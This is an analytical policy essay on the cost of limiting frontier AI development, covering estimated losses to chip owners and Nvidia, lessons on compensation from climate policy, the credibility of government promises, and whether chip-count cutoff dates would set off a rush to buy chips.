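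Counting the building, the site's owner would lose between $5 billion and $32 billion if training stopped. If new chip sales stopped too, the owner could gain or lose up to $21 billion. Withdrawing the chips would cost the owner $51 billion to $56 billion. The owner has spent $50 billion in every case, so the amount spent is a poor guide to the loss.

### Which assumptions matter most

The gain in the second scenario depends on people continuing to want today's models. If they lost interest and rents kept falling by 15 percent a year, the $12 billion gain on the chips would become a loss of $6 billion. Any gain would come from customers, who would rent old chips for longer at higher prices.

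The cost of withdrawing the chips depends on how fast they would have lost value anyway. The owner loses $56 billion on the chips if rents would have fallen by 20 percent a year without a limit, and $38 billion if they would have fallen by 40 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the value of a 100-megawatt site at about $10 billion over 12 years, or $100 billion for a gigawatt. An owner seeking compensation would much prefer that figure, but it covers more than twice as many years and measures the total value of a project, not the current value of its chips.

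Age makes a bigger difference than any of these. When the chips are two years old, their remaining three years of rent are worth only $17 billion after running costs. Their book value would still be $23 billion under a six-year depreciation schedule, and the owner paid $35 billion for them. Withdrawing only chips more than two years old would impose a much smaller loss, although the owner could still make a useful amount of money from them. The choice between these values is a matter for the buyout rules.

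### The whole industry

The world's 20 million H100-equivalents equal about 17 sites like this one. Not all of those chips are new, so suppose they are one year old on average. The same arithmetic then gives the ranges below. The lower rents again depend on how much inference people buy.

| Who is affected | Training stops | New chip sales also stop | Existing chips also withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
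| Owners of installed chips | Loss of $60 billion to $305 billion | Gain of $270 billion to loss of $140 billion | Loss of about $500 billion |
| Owners of buildings and power | Loss of up to $90 billion | Loss of $90 billion to $175 billion | Loss of $90 billion to $175 billion |
| Nvidia's shareholders | Loss of $0.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion | Loss of $3.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion | Loss of about $3.6 trillion |

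The figures in the first two rows are probably too low, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, Nvidia's data center sales in a single quarter would add more than 3 million H100-equivalents. If the world now has 30 million, the figures in both rows would be 50% higher.

The table attributes about $3.6 trillion of Nvidia's $3.9 trillion market value to data centers, because they bring in 93 percent of its revenue. It assumes that a training ban would permanently remove 15 to 30 percent of data center sales. If all sales stopped except replacements for broken chips, Nvidia might sell 2 million H100-equivalents a year, worth $60 billion. That is about a seventh of its data center business's current sales rate of $430 billion a year. These proportions are crude, and investors might react more calmly or much less calmly.

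Chipmakers lose the most because their new chips compete with the ones they have already sold. Each new generation lowers the rent that owners can charge for the last. When sales stop, owners keep their old chips longer and charge more for them, while the chipmaker earns nothing from new ones. Cloud companies also lose some future profit, but they avoid paying for the chips. Nvidia avoids much less spending because its gross margin is about 75 percent, so it saves only about $25 in production costs for each $100 of sales it loses.

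Nvidia might still have to pay its suppliers if a limit stopped its sales. It has promised them $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware. It expects to pay $203 billion of this in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If its sales stopped in January, Nvidia would have to take components it couldn't use or persuade memory makers to absorb the loss. South Korean memory makers would quickly complain to their government.

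Under Plan A, which lets the world's compute keep growing, Nvidia could gain, while owners of old chips would not benefit from scarcity. So a limit on algorithms and a limit on chips cause losses for different companies, and the two might have very different opponents.

### The cost of dismantling the supply chain

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), by the AI researcher David Krueger, goes further than all three scenarios. It proposes that governments remove advanced AI chips from data centers and shut down the plants that make them, along with the machines those plants need. Krueger suggests that governments could buy out the companies and pay people who hand over unregistered chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up," but he doesn't estimate the price. He thinks consumers would mainly lose AI itself, because phones and laptops haven't improved much lately.

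As a rough minimum, the owners would lose about $5 trillion to $6 trillion. This counts Nvidia at $3.9 trillion and, at late-2025 prices, TSMC at more than $1 trillion and ASML at about $400 billion. Installed chips and buildings add around $600 billion. The lower figure assumes that governments let TSMC and ASML keep the half of their business that doesn't depend on AI, and let Nvidia keep its graphics cards. Both figures leave out AI developers, cloud companies' future profits, memory makers and Chinese chipmakers. The lower figure is a sixth of America's annual output. At 0.1 percent of GDP a year, the most that any country spends on coal compensation, the United States would need more than 160 years to pay it.

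The most detailed public argument about this cost is in the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. A reader asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't destroy the chips, factories and lithography machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The reader said the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the deal collapsed. The reader admitted that compensation would be expensive and the stock market would crash, but guessed that the loss would be at most twice as large as under Plan A, since Plan A would also wipe out the growth investors expect.

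Another commenter objected that a hundred-year delay is much more than twice as bad for investors as a ten-year one, especially when Plan A allows a lot of growth in between. The first reader accepted this but pointed out that Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown, and that nobody would know whether it would end. The reader now guessed that Plan A's crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as the crash from dismantling. The other commenter thought even 30 percent might be too high.

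Simple discounting suggests that the revised guess is reasonable. If investors discount the future at 3.5 percent a year, a ten-year delay like Plan A's cuts the present value of a distant payoff by 29 percent, and a hundred-year delay cuts it by 97 percent. Plan A's loss is therefore about 30 percent of the loss from the longer delay. At a 7 percent discount rate, it is about half. This calculation ignores the growth that Plan A allows in the meantime, which would make its crash smaller, and the chance that the temporary shutdown becomes permanent, which would make the crash larger.

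One Plan A author replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, and was more worried about secret projects than about the price. The first reader still considered the initial crash and the accompanying industry outcry one of the main political obstacles to both plans. On these numbers, chipmakers and investors would have reason to fight either plan because they would stand to lose trillions of dollars.

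## Whether payment reduces industry opposition

Every proposal to spare or pay the owners assumes that people fight a limit less when they lose less from it. The best evidence on this comes from climate policy, and it is stronger for voters and workers than for companies.

### Coal towns that voted for the government closing their mines

In October 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with mining companies and unions to close 28 coal mines in three provinces by the end of 2019. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. The others got €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining. The government also promised the mining areas €250 million in support and investment by 2027, or about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 jobs that would disappear.

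Six months later, Spain held a general election. Compared with the four previous elections, the Socialists' vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in 108 municipalities in or near the coalfields than in 416 others in the same provinces. The gap between the two groups had been steady since 2008, so the agreement is a plausible cause, although other changes after 2016, such as in campaign spending, may have contributed. Towns that lose jobs to foreign competition usually vote against the governing party, so even keeping the same vote share would have been a good result for the Socialists.

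The payments to individual miners don't seem to explain the gain, which was no larger in municipalities with more miners. It was larger in Asturias, where more miners belong to unions. The unions had helped negotiate the deal, held local meetings to explain it, and endorsed the Socialists before the election. But this compares one province with two others, and the provinces might differ in many other ways.

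The mining companies signed too, but they were in a weak position. The industry depended on state aid, and EU rules required uncompetitive mines that received it to close by the end of 2018. The owners were giving up an already failing business, whereas AI companies would be giving up one they expect to grow enormously.

Surveys also find that voters support compensation. For *Creating Climate Coalitions*, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley surveyed people in the United States and India about who should get help with the costs of climate change and climate policy. Costik's summary reports that average voters in both countries showed considerable support for sending money to the most vulnerable. People in coal regions preferred spending that benefits the whole community to payments only for workers who lose their jobs. In a separate survey of 248 people in Appalachia and 1,001 Americans elsewhere,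 both groups supported paying for workers' health care, pensions and lost income, according to Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Fossil Fuel communities support climate policy coupled with just transition assistance*. Surveys about hypothetical policies probably overstate support, because respondents haven't seen advertisements against those policies.

These results suggest that an AI limit should offer something to the counties that host data centers and the electricians who build them. They provide little evidence about whether Nvidia would accept a limit in exchange for payment.

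### What companies spent to stop a climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 is a better test of whether payment reduces opposition from companies. It would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it, but it never passed the Senate. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending at the time.

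Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill without relying on what the companies said about themselves. While Congress debated the bill, people could bet on whether a law like it would pass. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the bill to hurt that company. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, lists Boeing, Ford, Marathon Oil and Walmart among the expected losers. General Electric expected to gain, and it also lobbied heavily.

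The more a company stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill, the more it spent on lobbying, but the losers' spending had more effect per dollar. Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. They suggest that losers may be better at organizing but don't have the data to test this. EPIC says the winners outspent the losers, while Gabbatiss says they spent comparable amounts. In either case, a government can't count on lobbying by companies that gain from a limit to offset lobbying by those that lose.

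Meng and Rode then modeled other ways Congress could have distributed free permits. According to the student newspaper Daily Nexus, they found that spreading extra permits evenly across the companies would have improved the bill's chances, and that giving more to the companies with the most to lose would have improved its chances further.

For example, suppose a bill would cost a company $1 billion, and $10 million of lobbying would cut the bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The lobbying would save the company $20 million on average, so it would be worth the money. If free permits reduced the company's loss to $400 million, the same lobbying would save only $8 million on average, which is less than it costs.

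No government has tested this allocation, but the real bill would already have given away more than four-fifths of the permits in its early years. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, an earlier paper by Meng, found that industries entitled to free permits did better in the stock market than similar ones that just missed out, but that the bill would still have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. The bill failed even though the permits reduced losses for the companies due to receive them. Other things also hurt it, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which led to the Democrats losing their filibuster-proof majority.

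The $700 million that companies spent is less than half a percent of that $150 billion. AI companies would have far more at stake. For a developer that stood to lose $200 billion from a limit, a $10 million campaign would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the limit by just 0.005 percentage points. If the government covered 90 percent of the loss, the campaign would need to cut that chance by only 0.05 points. Lobbying has diminishing returns, so partial compensation would probably lead the developer to spend less on it, but I doubt the developer would stop.

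### When nobody knows who will lose

People can also oppose a policy that would benefit most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains how this can happen even if everyone is rational and risk-neutral.

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 40 know that a reform will gain them $200 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain $200 and 40 will lose $200, but none of them knows which. The reform would leave 60 people better off and bring a net gain of $4,000. But each of the 60 uncertain voters faces an expected loss of about $67, so they all vote no and the reform fails. They never find out who would have gained, so they will vote the same way next time. But if a reform passes by mistake, the losers find out who they are and can then repeal it.

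An AI limit would create plenty of this uncertainty. If new chip sales stopped, for instance, owners of installed chips could gain or lose money, depending on rents. A cloud company that doesn't know which to expect may lobby against the limit even if the limit would make it richer.

Compensation could solve the problem. If the government promised to repay every loser in full, each uncertain voter would expect to gain $67 and the reform would pass. Repaying the losers would cost $8,000, which the winners could cover from their gains of $12,000. But after the reform, the 60 winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that such payments "may be time-inconsistent," meaning that the people who promised them have a reason to break the promise once they have what they wanted. If the uncertain voters foresee this, they will vote against the reform.

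Uncertainty doesn't always help the status quo. A published 2004 comment on their model, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argues that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it favors, and they then vote to keep it. A cloud company that had rebuilt its business around inference might likewise support keeping an agreement that favored inference, much as DuPont came to support rules that favored its new products.

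### Why losers doubt the promise

A chip owner can lobby, sue or threaten to move abroad before a limit takes effect. It has less leverage to secure payment once it has scrapped its chips and its engineers have left, because it is then one of many companies asking the government for money and is probably unpopular.

Americans doubt promises of this kind. In a 2022 survey reported in *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, Gazmararian and Tingley asked about 3,000 people to imagine that the federal government had promised a ten-year investment in their area. Only 29 percent were certain that the investment would continue, and the rest were unsure or expected the government to cut it. Local officials were more doubtful than the public, and only 11 percent said the federal government had always kept its economic promises to their area.

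They had reason to doubt. Most of the acid rain law's money for displaced workers was still unspent more than four years later. In September 2022, a month after Congress passed large clean energy subsidies, about half of Americans expected Republicans and fossil fuel companies to try to reverse them. In July 2025, a Republican Congress ended many of those subsidies early.

Companies also invest less when governments break their promises. *Asking People, Communities, and Companies* cites an estimate that when European governments cut subsidies they had already granted, investment fell by 45 percent in solar power and 16 percent in wind.

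Compensation costs more when owners doubt that the government will keep paying. Suppose an owner would lose $1 billion, and the government offers to pay it back in ten equal annual installments, starting now. If the owner sees a 10 percent chance each year that a new government will stop the payments for good, it expects to receive about $650 million, even before allowing for interest. The government would have to promise $1.54 billion to make the offer worth $1 billion to the owner, over $500 million more than if the owner trusted the promise.

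*Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up* (Gazmararian and Tingley, 2022) reports survey experiments in which people were more willing to accept policies that would eliminate jobs in their community when the compensation was credible. They were also more willing to retrain for clean energy work if the government had limited its own ability to back out. This is evidence that credibility matters to the public, although an AI company's lawyers would examine the terms much more closely.

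### Making the promise believable

The simplest remedy is to pay before the owner gives anything up. The next government then can't withhold the money, but the owner could take it and delay closing its cluster while lobbying for repeal. Paying in stages, as inspectors certify that each batch of chips has been given up, limits what either side can lose. This works well for hardware but badly for research, because nobody can certify that a company has given up an idea.

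Escrow means giving the money to a third party, which releases it once the owner has complied. The United States and Iran used it despite their hostility when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. They put $1 billion of frozen Iranian assets in an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans with claims against Iran. A tribunal in The Hague decided who got paid, and Iran was supposed to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion. Iran let the balance fall below the minimum in the 1990s, but by then the tribunal had settled most of the big claims.

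An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, with inspectors in place of the tribunal. The main difficulty is the size of the deposit. If losses on installed chips were $500 billion, governments would have to borrow a vast sum and leave it in a bank, and voters might ask why it wasn't being spent on schools. A government could keep the deposit smaller by putting money in escrow for one stage of closures at a time.

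An owner could also ask for a contract enforceable in court. American law offers some reassurance that such a contract would hold. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The government pays such judgments from a permanent fund, so a hostile Congress can't block payment simply by refusing to vote the money.

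But the contract didn't stop Congress from changing the rules, and some of the banks spent another decade in court over what they were owed. A large cloud company could wait that long, but a small one with loans to repay couldn't, so money in escrow would be worth more to small owners than a right to sue.

### When payment invites more lobbying

Owners could spend their compensation on a campaign to repeal the limit. I think this risk is minor with the biggest companies, which can already afford as much lobbying as they want. Meng and Rode's results suggest that a company's lobbying spending depends on what it still has to gain or lose. Compensation that owners would forfeit if the limit were repealed would therefore be safer than an unconditional payment. The government could also forbid recipients from spending the compensation on politics, but they could use other money, and American courts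 would probably strike down a wider ban on political speech that companies fund themselves.

A bigger worry is that companies will demand more, because if a government gives the most to the companies with the most to lose, every company has a reason to claim a large loss. The acid rain program's special allocation rules came from this kind of pressure. Share prices, which Meng and Rode used to identify losers, are harder to distort than testimony. But privately held developers don't have them, and a company like Google has so many businesses that its share price reveals little about the effect of one rule.

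Meng and Rode acknowledge that rewarding opponents could be unpopular and have unintended political consequences. Companies that supported an AI limit early might be especially annoyed if the money went to those that fought it. A fixed total budget would help, as it did with the acid rain allowances.

### What AI companies say and spend

AI companies disagree about limits. Many employees of frontier companies signed the July open letter on pacing, and in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But neither Amodei nor OpenAI has proposed a halt.

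Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that predictions of doom scare people away from investments that would make AI safer. He also said that companies asking governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest. Huang also has a conflict of interest, because most of Nvidia's revenue comes from chips that a limit would affect.

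Most of the political money supports fewer rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In early 2026, Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. These early commitments amount to more than $9 against strict rules for every $1 in favor.

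Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on AI and many other subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These sums are tiny compared with what the companies would have at stake under a frontier AI limit, so they could easily spend much more if Congress seriously considered one.

Much of this money has gone into fights over modest rules. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Complying would have cost those developers very little. They may have feared what the bill would lead to, or having to follow different rules in every state. Either way, a government couldn't have ended the opposition by paying their compliance costs.

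### The limit itself or a rival's exemption

Some developers say they would accept a slower pace if everyone else did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer slower progress but couldn't slow down while China was building the same technology. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if the race were only between them. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework reflects a similar concern by letting the company relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

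Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year while they race. If both stop training, each earns $25 billion because it spends less on research. If only one stops, it loses its customers and earns $5 billion. Neither would stop alone, but each would welcome a limit that also bound the other. The government wouldn't need to pay them to accept it, but it would need inspectors whom both trusted.

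Developers also have a self-interested reason to promise to stop if everyone else does. The promise makes them look responsible, and they give up nothing by making it while nobody expects everyone else to stop. Letting outsiders inspect its clusters now, or spending its lobbying budget to push for a verified agreement, would be stronger evidence that a developer means it.

Universal coverage wouldn't help Nvidia, because it sells to both developers in the example and would lose twice as many sales if both stopped. A developer with a clear lead might also prefer the race, because a limit would let its rivals catch up. A government could therefore offer inspection to developers that fear their rivals and reserve compensation for suppliers, whose losses don't depend on whether anyone cheats.

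### What money can't replace

Some owners wouldn't sell at any price a government would pay. If a founder believes the company will be worth ten times its current value, full compensation at the market price looks like a 90 percent loss. Investors in AI developers tend to share this kind of optimism.

Market position is also hard to value. A cloud company that gives up its chips for cash also loses customers, who may not return if the agreement ends. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could reject a payment that would satisfy the other shareholders.

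Several developers also have a mission. OpenAI says it exists to make sure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's founders wanted a company concerned with safety to be at the frontier. People who believe their work makes the world safer won't stop for money, but they might stop if they thought a limit would do more for safety than they could. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised, with no provision for compensation, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

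The industry's case against limits is mostly about losses to other people. It argues that better models will speed up medicine and economic growth, so more people will die if those models are delayed. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Industry advocates also warn that China would keep developing AI, that nobody knows which systems are dangerous until people use them, and that strict rules would protect big companies from startups.

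The warning about China is an argument for inspection and wide membership. The warning about startups is partly valid, since rights based on existing chips favor companies that already have them. The objection about delay is the hardest to dismiss. Existing models could still do a great deal of useful work, but a limit lasting decades might postpone treatments that only a better model would find. Compensating shareholders would not help the patients who need those treatments, so a government that paid the owners in full would still have to persuade everyone else that the danger justified the delay.

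## Whether a cutoff date starts a rush to build

A government that exempts existing chips from a limit, or pays their owners, has to say which chips count as existing. If it announces that every chip running by next January 1 may keep running, companies have a reason to buy more chips before then. A promise meant to win over owners could therefore increase the number of chips before the limit begins. The MIRI draft doesn't name such a date, but owners could keep the chips they had when its production limits took effect, so companies could also benefit from buying early under that agreement.

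### The builder's choice

A company gains by buying a chip early if:

Chance of the rule × value of the right > cost of buying early

The right is worth what someone would pay, after the date, for permission to run one more chip. Buying early costs the interest on the money, plus what the buyer would have saved by waiting for a better chip, minus whatever the chip earns in the meantime.

Suppose the right would be worth $20,000 under the rule, and buying a year early costs $5,000. If the company sees a 10 percent chance of the rule, the right is worth $2,000 to it on average, so it waits. It buys early if it sees more than a 25 percent chance, because the right is then worth more than $5,000 on average. A rush could therefore start long before a limit was likely to pass.

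Other designs reward early buyers less.

| How the rule assigns rights | Value of buying one extra chip | Chance of the rule at which buying pays |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting right for every chip in place on the date | $20,000 | 25 percent |
| The same, but rights shrink by two-thirds each year | $7,400 | 68 percent |
| Average number of chips over the three years before the date | $6,700 | 75 percent |
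| Fixed total, shared out by chips owned on the date | $6,000 | 83 percent |
| Chips owned on a date already past | $0 | Never |

The second row uses the earlier schedule in which an owner gets 148 chip-years out of 400. In the third row, a chip bought in the last of the three years counts as a third of a chip.

The fourth row again uses Alder and Birch, which own 60,000 chips each and share 90,000 rights. If Alder buys 30,000 more chips, its share rises from 45,000 rights to 54,000, a gain of 0.3 rights per new chip. If Birch does the same, both have 45,000 rights again, and each owns 45,000 chips that it may not run, up from 15,000. The limit still holds, but the extra chips would be available to anyone who broke it.

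If the cutoff date is in the past, a company gets no right from buying a new chip and might have to leave it idle, so companies have a reason to stop buying. A company might still buy chips in the hope of getting the date moved. If it would gain $20,000 per chip by succeeding and be left with a useless $30,000 chip otherwise, it would need to be more than 60 percent sure of success to justify the purchase, even ignoring the cost of buying early.

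### What owners do after the date

Rules that treat new equipment more strictly than old are common in American law. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) gives two reasons for their popularity. Owners of existing plants can organize against a rule, but future owners of unbuilt plants can't, because they don't yet know they will own one. Strict rules for newcomers also protect existing companies from competition.

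Rules that make new equipment more expensive keep old equipment in use for longer. Suppose a machine earns $5,000 a year and its upkeep costs $1,000 in the first year, $2,000 in the second, and so on. The owner scraps it after five years, when a year's upkeep costs as much as the machine earns. If a new rule makes replacements more expensive, fewer companies buy them, and old machines earn more. If the machine now earns $7,000 a year, the owner keeps it for seven years.

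The evidence mostly supports this. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, whom Stavins cites, found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Gruenspecht estimated that strict 1981 car standards cut new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Because drivers kept older, dirtier cars, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than without the standards, but 4.5 percent lower by 1990.

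An old AI chip does less computing than a new one for the same electricity, so keeping it in service doesn't defeat a limit the way keeping a dirty old car does. But AI regulators would face a problem that arose under the power plant rules. Those rules also covered old plants once their owners made major modifications, so owners put off efficiency upgrades and fought over what counted as routine maintenance. A rule that spared existing clusters would have to specify how many chips an owner can replace before the cluster counts as new.

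### Selling oil before a climate law

Most of that evidence is about what owners do once a rule exists, but research on the "green paradox" looks at what they do beforehand. If oil producers expect a law to limit future sales, they have a reason to sell more now, which lowers the price and raises consumption.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, illustrate this with a simple model in which oil use would fall by 83 percent by 2110 without a law. A law requires the same cut by 2050. Producers then can't sell all the oil they had planned to sell after 2050, so they sell some of it earlier.

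To test the idea, they compared daily oil futures prices with betting odds on the Waxman-Markey climate bill. Prices fell when the odds of passage rose. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 to 4 percent, and that the deliberations alone added one to three days' worth of consumption.

*Green expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) found a similar effect for coal. Coal futures rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010, apparently because the prospect of a law had led companies to store less coal or otherwise change their stocks. The legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2 percent of annual US emissions.

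 Once the bill was dead, coal was worth keeping for later again.

Norman and Schlenker object that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill unfolded the same week, and that neither betting odds nor web searches show exactly when traders learned the news. The uncertain timing is the smaller problem, since Monday's coal prices would reflect anything traders had learned over the weekend.

The acid rain program gave coal companies several years' warning, which seems to have done little harm. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, found strong evidence that coal prices fell after the announcement, but only some indication that power plants burned more coal and none that they switched to dirtier coal. They conclude that market conditions and other regulations largely prevented a rise in emissions before the limits took effect.

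A company seeking rights buys something that a law would make more valuable, unlike oil producers, who hurry to extract oil before a law makes it less valuable. Training runs are a closer parallel to oil. Under the MIRI draft, developers could keep using models they had already trained, so each would want to finish its largest run before the ban, perhaps by cutting short its safety tests. Setting the baseline for chips at a past date wouldn't prevent that.

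### Refrigerant makers and their baselines

The ozone treaty offers a closer comparison with chips, because it bases future rights on past quantities. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, warned about inflated baselines in 2007. EIA's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007) charts one developing country's CFC consumption, which bulged just before and during 1995 to 1997, the years that set its baseline. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one unnamed country and the group was campaigning for an earlier freeze.

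The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* bases rich countries' HCFC production limits on levels in 1989, which had already passed when they agreed to the limits. In 2007, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol set developing countries' baseline at the average of 2009 and 2010 levels, which were still in the future (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*). EIA had wanted to use 2007 levels and expected consumption to grow by 10.9 percent a year. At that rate, the 2009–2010 average would be about 30 percent above 2007 even if no country inflated its baseline.

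China's HFC producers provide the clearest case of a rush. In 2016, governments agreed that China's HFC limits would depend partly on its output and use from 2020 to 2022. Producers had seen prices rise when China introduced HCFC quotas, and some hurried to finish new HFC plants before 2020, according to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). In 2019, the industry added capacity for 80,000 tons a year of R32, a coolant for home air conditioners, and 90,000 tons a year of two other HFCs.

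A price war followed. Companies expected their market shares in the baseline years to determine their quotas, so they kept producing even though the market was weak. SMM's *Air conditioning start-up in peak season* (2021) describes them as "selling more and more at a loss." In 2020, Juhua raised its refrigerant output and sales by more than 20 percent while its profit fell by nearly 90 percent. A competitor, Sanmei, cut production instead, and its profit fell by about 60 percent. The pandemic probably explains part of both declines, but Juhua's expansion is hard to explain without the quotas.

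The quotas did become valuable. R32 prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance makers' association. India's baseline years run from 2024 to 2026, and its producers have responded similarly. In January 2026, the Indian company SRF (2026) told investors that strong demand should help "maximize our production quota." Gujarat Fluorochemicals (2026) planned to open more R32 capacity between July and September. Chemical Weekly's *GFL to expand refrigerant capacity; sets up semiconductor-focused chemicals arm* (2026) reports that the company wants to use its full entitlement under the treaty. Indians are also buying many more air conditioners, so these companies might have expanded anyway.

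It is harder to say how much the rush weakened the limits. China's HFC consumption in 2023 was 85 percent of its cap, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, so consumption could legally grow by almost 18 percent. But the formula for the cap also adds an allowance based on China's old HCFC baseline, which would have left some room even if producers hadn't rushed. HFC production and consumption in developing countries started to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). A drop right after China's baseline years is consistent with companies having inflated their output, but doesn't prove that they did.

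### Chinese orders before US export controls

AI companies have already rushed to buy chips before a deadline. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new US export controls. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800 chips due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. In October, the United States banned exports of the A800 with 30 days' notice, and a few days later it told Nvidia that the ban applied immediately. That stopped most of the 2024 deliveries.

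In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. On April 9, the US government began requiring a license for it, without a grace period. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. The popularity of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had also increased demand, so not all of the orders were stockpiling.

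Longer notice seems to have allowed a bigger rush to buy chipmaking machines. The Dutch government announced controls in March 2023 that took effect in September, and let companies use existing licenses until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders, which probably explains some of the increase.

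### How fast AI companies could build

If a cutoff were announced a year ahead, Nvidia's current sales would add about 14 million H100-equivalents to the world's 20 million before it took effect, even if nobody rushed. This assumes the earlier price of $30,000 each. Nvidia can't easily make many more, because new plants for chips and memory take years to build. If a rush raised output by 15 percent, it would add about 2 million, so on these numbers the year's delay would add about seven times as much computing capacity as the rush.

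Supply limits would also turn part of the rush into a bidding war. Nvidia could raise its prices, and big cloud companies could outbid universities and smaller countries. The total number of chips would hardly change, but the richest buyers would end up with more of the rights.

Power and construction limit a rush to build only if the rule counts chips that are running. Connecting a large new data center to the grid often takes several years, although xAI fitted out an old factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in about four months in 2024, partly by bringing in gas turbines. If the rule counted all the chips a company owned, the company could stockpile them in a warehouse. Late in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was a shortage of powered buildings and that he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in. A rule that counted such chips would reward Microsoft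 for buying them.

### Whether states would race

Governments have also rushed to build weapons before arms agreements. When the Washington naval conference opened in November 1921, the United States proposed scrapping battleships still under construction. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu* less than three weeks earlier, but the Americans considered it unfinished. Japan refused to give it up. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, in exchange for scrapping older ships.

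In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from October 31. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union also tested heavily that autumn. Both countries wanted the results while they could still get them, and weren't trying to earn a larger allowance. An AI developer would have the same reason to rush a last training run before a cutoff.

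If an AI agreement gave each country an allowance based on the chips it held on a future date, the American and Chinese governments would have reason to subsidize chip purchases before then. The United States could probably buy more, since its companies have priority access to Nvidia's output, so China would have reason to reject the date. The Washington Naval Treaty set fixed limits on battleship tonnage, 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, so once negotiators had settled those numbers, building another ship couldn't raise a country's limit.

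### What each remedy costs

A past baseline removes the reward for buying more chips. When the US Congress passed a law limiting HFCs in December 2020, it based the limits mainly on the years 2011 to 2013. But somebody has to establish who owned which chips on the chosen date. Scher and Thiergart suggest locating chips at a starting point through owners' reports, inspections or monitoring of chip factories. Inspectors can count the chips in a building today, but to learn what was there 18 months ago they would need sales and shipping records, which would miss smuggled chips. A past date also hurts companies that bought chips after it in good faith, and in a fast-growing industry those chips could be most of the stock. A date only a few months back would hurt fewer of these companies.

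Averaging over several years makes a last-minute purchase less valuable, but it penalizes recent entrants like Birch. Averaging over future years can also prolong the rush, as it did for Chinese refrigerants.

Secrecy works best when one government acts alone, as the H20 rule showed. Two presidents could perhaps agree on a freeze in private, but a US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and dozens of other countries would have to join. Investors responded to daily changes in the odds of Waxman-Markey, so companies would probably start buying as soon as talks looked serious, and those whose lobbyists heard first would benefit most.

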